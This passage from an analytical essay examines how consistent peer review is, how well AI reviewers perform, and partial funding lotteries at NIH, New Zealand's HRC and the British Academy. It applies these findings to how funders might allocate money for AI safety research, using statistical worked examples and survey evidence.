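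We would expect this if models from the same company share preferences, good or bad. Running one model many times would not help, because averaging cannot remove an error common to every run.

Evidence on whether AI scores track paper quality is mixed. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), three models gave higher scores to 200 accepted ICLR papers than to 100 rejected ones, with medians two points apart, the same gap as for human reviewers. *PRISM* (2026) instead measured features of written reviews, such as how well they assess novelty and prioritise issues. On these features, reviews from five AI systems barely differed between accepted and rejected papers, while human reviews did differ. Both studies are limited as tests of validity because their benchmark is conference decisions, which are noisy and partly reflect the human reviews.

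Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, avoided that problem by asking scientists to rate research ideas that AI had generated based on the scientists' own papers. AI judges' ratings of those ideas had a correlation of at most 0.35 with the scientists' ratings. The AI ratings also clustered in the upper middle of the scale, and bunched scores give a conference little help in choosing papers. Expert opinion is also an imperfect standard, because Bao and colleagues found that human conference reviewers agree on which of two papers is better only 61% of the time.

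Cortes and Lawrence argue that if errors are unavoidable, inconsistent ones may be better, because they don't shut out the same kind of paper every time. If one human committee wrongly rejects a paper, its author can submit it to another, but resubmitting would not help if every conference relied on the same AI reviewer.

### What one decision reveals

Under the model in the worked example, an accepted paper has about a 63% chance of belonging in the true top 22.7%, and a rejected paper about an 11% chance. If someone picked one accepted and one rejected paper at random, the rejected one would be better only about one time in eight. Decisions are therefore informative on average, but much less so for papers near the acceptance cutoff.

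This makes a single rejection weak evidence that a paper is bad. A paper whose true quality is exactly at the acceptance line has about a 39% chance of acceptance each time, and a 78% chance of at least one acceptance in three tries, assuming equally selective conferences and independent reviews. Cortes and Lawrence found that at least 427 of the 1,264 papers rejected in 2014 later appeared at other venues. An author can usually judge whether a paper needs more work better from the written reviews than from the decision.

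Hiring committees see which papers were accepted but rarely how many times each was submitted. A paper of median quality has a 12% chance of acceptance each time it is submitted, but a 32% chance of getting in within three tries. A publication count therefore partly measures how often someone submits. Cortes and Lawrence warn particularly against judging early-career researchers this way, because such researchers have few papers over which luck can average out.

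A funder of AI safety research should be even more cautious, because "true quality" in these calculations is only what the conference's reviewers would think on average. Those reviewers may value originality or technical skill without considering how much a paper would reduce risks from AI. An acceptance is moderate evidence of technical competence, and a rejection is weak evidence against it unless the reviews identify a specific error that the funder can check.

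## Partial lotteries and the funding of AI safety research

If reviewers can spot weak proposals but struggle to rank strong ones, a funder could choose among the strong ones by lottery. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, propose a two-stage version for NIH. Reviewers would decide which applications have merit, and a computer would then draw winners from that pool until the money runs out. If NIH could afford to fund 10% of applications, the pool might contain the top 20–30%. Losing applications would enter the next drawing four months later without being rewritten.

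The low agreement that Pier and colleagues found among NIH reviewers strengthens the case for partial lotteries, but Fang and Casadevall see fairness as the main benefit. A reviewer's preference for famous names or established fields cannot affect a random draw.

Some schemes fund the best proposals outright and draw lots only among the next group. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* argues that this version is better and reports that Germany's Volkswagen Foundation has piloted it.

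### Do scores predict results?

Drawing lots among strong proposals would not lower the quality of funded research if the proposals' scores had no relation to how well the research turned out. Two analyses of the same NIH data give different impressions of how strong that relation is. Li and Agha (2015) studied more than 130,000 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. According to *Alternative models*, they found that grants with scores one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer patents building on the work.

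In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reanalysed the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, because NIH now rarely funds grants with worse scores. Within that group, the percentile explained only about 1% of the variance in productivity. In a random pair of grants, one with above-median citations and one with below-median, the more cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time. Only grants in the top two percentiles had clearly more citations than the rest.

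Both results can be true. Range restriction accounts for part of the difference, since explaining 1% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09, which under the normal model would be about 0.19 across all applications. A weak correlation can also occur alongside a large difference in averages. Fang and colleagues' fitted line drops by 9.6 citations per percentile, so grants ten percentiles apart would differ by 96 citations on average, while the median grant had 128. Citations vary so much that the score is nearly useless for predicting how many one grant will produce, but a funder making hundreds of awards would still get more citations by following the scores.

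That slope may be too steep. The top two percentiles account for some of it. Fang and colleagues also point out that NIH became more selective while papers in general were gaining more citations, which would create a correlation even if reviewers had no foresight. Well-known applicants may also get both better scores and more citations regardless of the quality of their science. Neither analysis can show what the rejected applications would have achieved. The data justify ignoring small differences in score, but they don't show that everything in the top 20% is equally good.

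### What a lottery costs

The normal model gives a rough price for a lottery. If a funder takes the top share p of proposals by score, their average true quality, in standard deviations above the mean of all proposals, is

average quality = √(panel reliability) × φ(z) / p

where z is the normal cut-off for the top share p and φ is the normal density. A random draw from a pool has the same expected quality as the pool, so for a lottery p is the share of proposals that enter the draw. The table applies this to a funder that supports 18 of 100 proposals, with NIH's panel reliability of 0.59 and fully valid scores.

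| How the funder chooses 18 proposals | Average true quality | Awards to the true top 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 18 by score | 1.12 | 10.9 |
| Top 9 by score, then 9 drawn from the next 18 | 1.05 | 10.1 |
| All 18 drawn from the top 36 | 0.80 | 7.7 |
| All 18 drawn from the full 100 | 0 | 3.2 |

The narrow lottery in the second row loses about 6% of the benefit of review, and the wide one in the third row loses 29%. Fang and Casadevall's example is closer to the wide lottery. Funding the top 10% of applications by strict ranking would give an average quality of 1.35. Drawing the same number at random from the top 20% would give 1.08, and from the top 30%, 0.89.

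These percentages are the same at any panel reliability, because its square root multiplies every row. The absolute loss shrinks as scores get noisier or less valid. At the panel reliability of 0.2 that Forscher and colleagues estimated, moving from strict ranking to the wide lottery would lower average quality from 0.65 to 0.46.

But if review scores carry any information about quality, a lottery lowers the expected quality of the funded work. To be worthwhile, it has to make up for that loss through cheaper review, less bias or something else the funder values.

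### Lotteries in practice

New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery since 2013 to award its Explorer Grants, which give NZ$150,000 to early-stage health research that might transform a field. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020) describe the procedure in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*. Three panel members read each anonymised six-page application and vote on whether it is viable and potentially transformative. An application enters the lottery if at least two of them vote yes. Between 2013 and 2019 the panels rejected 308 of 394 applications, and the Council funded 56 of the other 86. In 2016 and 2018 it could afford to fund every application in the pool. Even with a lottery, then, reviewers decided the outcome of most applications.

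Chance plays a larger part at the British Academy, which has used a lottery since 2022 for its small grants in the humanities and social sciences. About 60% of applications pass the quality threshold and enter the draw, according to its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). If the scores were as reliable as NIH's and the top 60% entered the draw, the average quality of funded proposals would be 0.49, less than half of what strict ranking would achieve. A funder may accept this for small grants, where detailed review costs a lot relative to the award.

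Applications to the Academy's scheme rose from about 600 to over 1,100 a round. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*, used two of the Academy's fellowship schemes as a comparison and estimated that about 500 more people applied each year. This is good for access, but it works against one of the trial's aims, to reduce the burden on assessors. Unless the number of awards also grows, more people spend time on applications that fail.

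The Academy reports that its award holders have become more diverse. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage made up 13% of applications and 11% of awards before the change, and 19% and 17% after it. The gap between the two shares stayed at two percentage points, so the increase in awards seems to come from a change in who applied rather than from less biased selection. Reviewers can still favour some applicants when they decide which applications enter the draw, even though the draw itself is random.

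Cousens (2019) warned in *Why can't we make research grant allocation systems more consistent?* that lotteries could make applications worse. There is little sign of this so far. The Academy's pass rate stayed at around 60% as applications grew, although its assessors may have adjusted their standards. In Liu and colleagues' survey of applicants in New Zealand, 75% said the lottery did not change how long they spent on their application. That is reassuring about quality, but it also means lotteries may save applicants less time than supporters hoped.

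### What applicants think

In the New Zealand survey, which only 39% of those invited answered, 63% of respondents accepted a lottery for Explorer Grants. For other grants, only 40% accepted one and 37% opposed it. Among winners, 78% accepted a lottery for Explorer Grants, compared with 44% of applicants whom the panel had declined. One respondent asked, "Why not just use the rank?" Ten respondents wanted the funder to support standout applications first and randomise the rest.

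The University of Leeds used a partial lottery in a small internal scheme, which Davies and Ingram evaluated in *Sceptics and champions* (2025). Of 26 new applications, reviewers rejected 14 and funded six outright, and the other six entered a draw for one award. Even so, three of the 12 applicants who answered a questionnaire said the element of chance had put them off. One was frustrated that a lower-scoring proposal could win funding when theirs did not.

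This complaint is correct, because a lottery will sometimes fund the proposal that reviewers liked less. But a funder can reply that another panel might have preferred that proposal. This reply is more convincing when the proposals' scores are close than when the lottery pool contains 60% of applicants.

### What the trials can measure

A lottery allows a fair comparison between researchers who received money and similar ones who did not. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024) used the New Zealand scheme to follow 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as those who lost (95% credible interval 0.67 to 1.39) and received 1.06 times as many citations (0.79 to 1.43). These intervals are consistent with a sizeable benefit, no effect or some harm, and the Health Economics Research Centre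 at Oxford, where some of the team work, calls the result inconclusive.

This study measured the effect of receiving money, not whether a lottery picks better research than a ranking. To find that out, funders would have to compare projects chosen by each method. Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, explain that this is hard because a call with 100 applications and a 10% success rate yields only ten awards to study, and major advances are rare and take years to appear.

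In the worked example, the wide lottery lowers average quality by 0.32 standard deviations. If the measured outcome has a correlation of 0.3 with true quality, the expected difference in outcomes is only about 0.1 standard deviations, and a trial would need more than 2,000 grants in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting it. A trial of the narrow lottery would need tens of thousands. Funders will probably have to decide whether to use lotteries without evidence from such trials.

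### How much do AI safety researchers agree?

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) provide some direct evidence on AI safety proposals. They collected human judgements to build a test of whether AI models can judge research ideas. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. The researchers then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them.

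Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals for the same question was better only 53% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Under the normal model, two reviewers whose scores correlate at r prefer the same proposal with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. A reliability of 0.34, as at NIH, gives 61%, the same rate Bao and colleagues reported for conference reviewers. A rate of 53% implies a single-reviewer reliability of about 0.09, though sampling error alone means it could be anywhere from zero to about 0.25.

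Range restriction probably explains some of this, because one AI model wrote all the proposals and each comparison was between answers to the same question. The researchers also worked fast. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that they spent about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, far less than a funder would spend on a large grant.

*Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) found similarly low agreement outside AI safety. Three graduate students with reviewing experience compared pairs of machine learning proposals, one AI-generated and one drawn from a published paper. All three agreed on only 5–12% of pairs. Since they could choose either proposal or a tie, random answers would all agree about 11% of the time.

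Discussing proposals in pairs did not generally make the safety researchers agree more with colleagues outside their own pair. Agreement between researchers in different pairs was 53% before discussion and 49% after. It reached 68% only for judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence after discussion, and that figure comes from 65 comparisons.

Human agreement in TASTE is 77%, meaning that other researchers' scores favored the same proposal as the reference researcher's 77% of the time, but this covers only 92 selected pairs. Baig and colleagues kept a pair only if one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart, and they limited each proposal to ten pairs. This was a sensible way to build a test with clear answers, but it removed the close calls that cause most disagreement at NIH and NeurIPS. A funder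 deciding between two proposals near its funding line should expect much less than 77% agreement.

The best AI model in the study, Claude Fable 5, matched the human labels on 60% of the pairs, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The other frontier models' scores could all have come from guessing. So none of the models tested could substitute for more human evaluators, even on pairs chosen for being relatively easy.

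Baig and colleagues also used transcripts of the discussions to classify why researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases, researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work on other systems. In 21%, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. About a third of disagreements came from misreading, confusing text or not knowing about earlier work. A funder can resolve many of these by letting applicants answer questions, which would be better than leaving them to a lottery.

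### Would a lottery suit AI safety funders?

Low reviewer agreement is one reason for funders of AI safety research to consider a partial lottery. Another is that they have no settled measure of success, so they can't easily show that their rankings are worth the effort. The field is also small enough that evaluators often know the applicants, and a draw would limit the influence of those relationships on close decisions. If applications are long, letting good ones re-enter a later draw would save work.

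That last benefit depends on the funder. Open Philanthropy, a major AI safety funder now called Coefficient Giving, asked for only a short expression of interest at the first stage of a call that covered research on testing AI capabilities. It expected to make grants of $0.2 million to $5 million, and invited existing institutions and people who wanted to start new ones. A lottery is awkward for a pool like this because one draw could commit 25 times as much money as another, and a small study and a new organisation are hard to treat as interchangeable.

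A stronger objection is that a few grants may produce most of the value. Suppose that the value of proposals follows a lognormal distribution in which the best tenth account for about three-quarters of the total, and that reviewers' scores track the logarithm of value as reliably as before. Strict ranking would then capture about 73% of the pool's value, the narrow lottery 70% and the wide lottery 44%. A wide lottery would therefore lose much of the value that ranking captures, but the case for a narrow one hardly changes, provided that the funder supports its top choices outright. These figures assume that reviewers can recognise exceptional proposals, and all three methods capture less if they can't.

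Some safety projects could also do harm, for example by publishing methods that make dangerous capabilities easier to build. A biomedical grant that fails usually just wastes money, and the model's quality scale does not include projects that do more harm than good. A funder that uses a lottery would need to check projects for harm separately before the draw, and should not let a high score for scientific merit offset a serious concern.

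Funders may also want to back a proposal that one evaluator champions and others dislike. Scores of 10, 3 and 2 have the same average as three scores of 5, but if rare successes matter most, the divisive proposal may be the better bet. Averaging ignores this difference, as does a lottery that gives both proposals the same odds. But a single very high score can be a mistake. At NIH's level of reliability, about two-thirds of the variance in single scores is error. It makes sense to ask champions for their reasons and have someone else check the factual ones before funding the proposal.

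These considerations allow for a lottery among similar, modest grants close to the funding line, such as short projects or stipends, but weigh strongly against one for the largest grants.

### Alternatives to a lottery

More independent scores would do more to improve decisions. In the worked example, doubling the number of reviewers per proposal from 2.8 to 5.6 would raise the average quality of funded proposals from 1.12 to 1.26. A funder could get much of that benefit with fewer extra reviews by sending only the proposals near the funding line to additional reviewers. The main constraint is probably the supply of qualified reviewers, since a day of an expert's time costs little compared with a grant of $200,000 or more. Reviewers should submit their scores before they talk to each other, or the extra scores will be less useful.

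Having several independent funders gives applicants more than one chance. If each of five funders has a 40% chance of accepting a good but unusual proposal, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts it is 92%. The same arithmetic applies to harmful projects. If each funder has a 10% chance of missing the danger, the chance that at least one funds the project is 41%. Both effects will be smaller if the funders consult the same advisers. Funders could judge merit separately while sharing concerns about harm.

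A funder could give all 36 proposals half the money instead of drawing 18 winners, and later extend the grants for projects that go well. It would then rely less on predictions and more on early results. *Alternative models* reports that most studies find diminishing returns to larger grants, which supports this approach, although the evidence is observational and based on publications and citations. Smaller first grants suit projects that can show something within a few months. They work badly for a new organisation that has to offer people stable jobs, and they add a second round of review.

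Keeping records is the cheapest of these options and would improve the others. A funder could save each evaluator's score from before discussion, note which applications each one championed, and have people who don't know the scores assess the results two or three years later. That assessment should measure more than whether another set of experts agrees. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* examines a test that about 394 applicants to MATS, an AI safety research fellowship, took in 2026. A link between test scores and selection rankings would show that two ways of judging applicants agree. The fellows' later research would be a better guide to whether either is valid.

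A small lottery could make these records more informative. A funder that supports only its highest-scoring proposals doesn't learn what the lower-scoring ones would have achieved. Funding some proposals at random from a wider range of scores would let it test whether scores predict results. But in the New Zealand study, a sample of 88 researchers was too small to show much, so safety funders would probably have to pool their records for years to get a useful answer.
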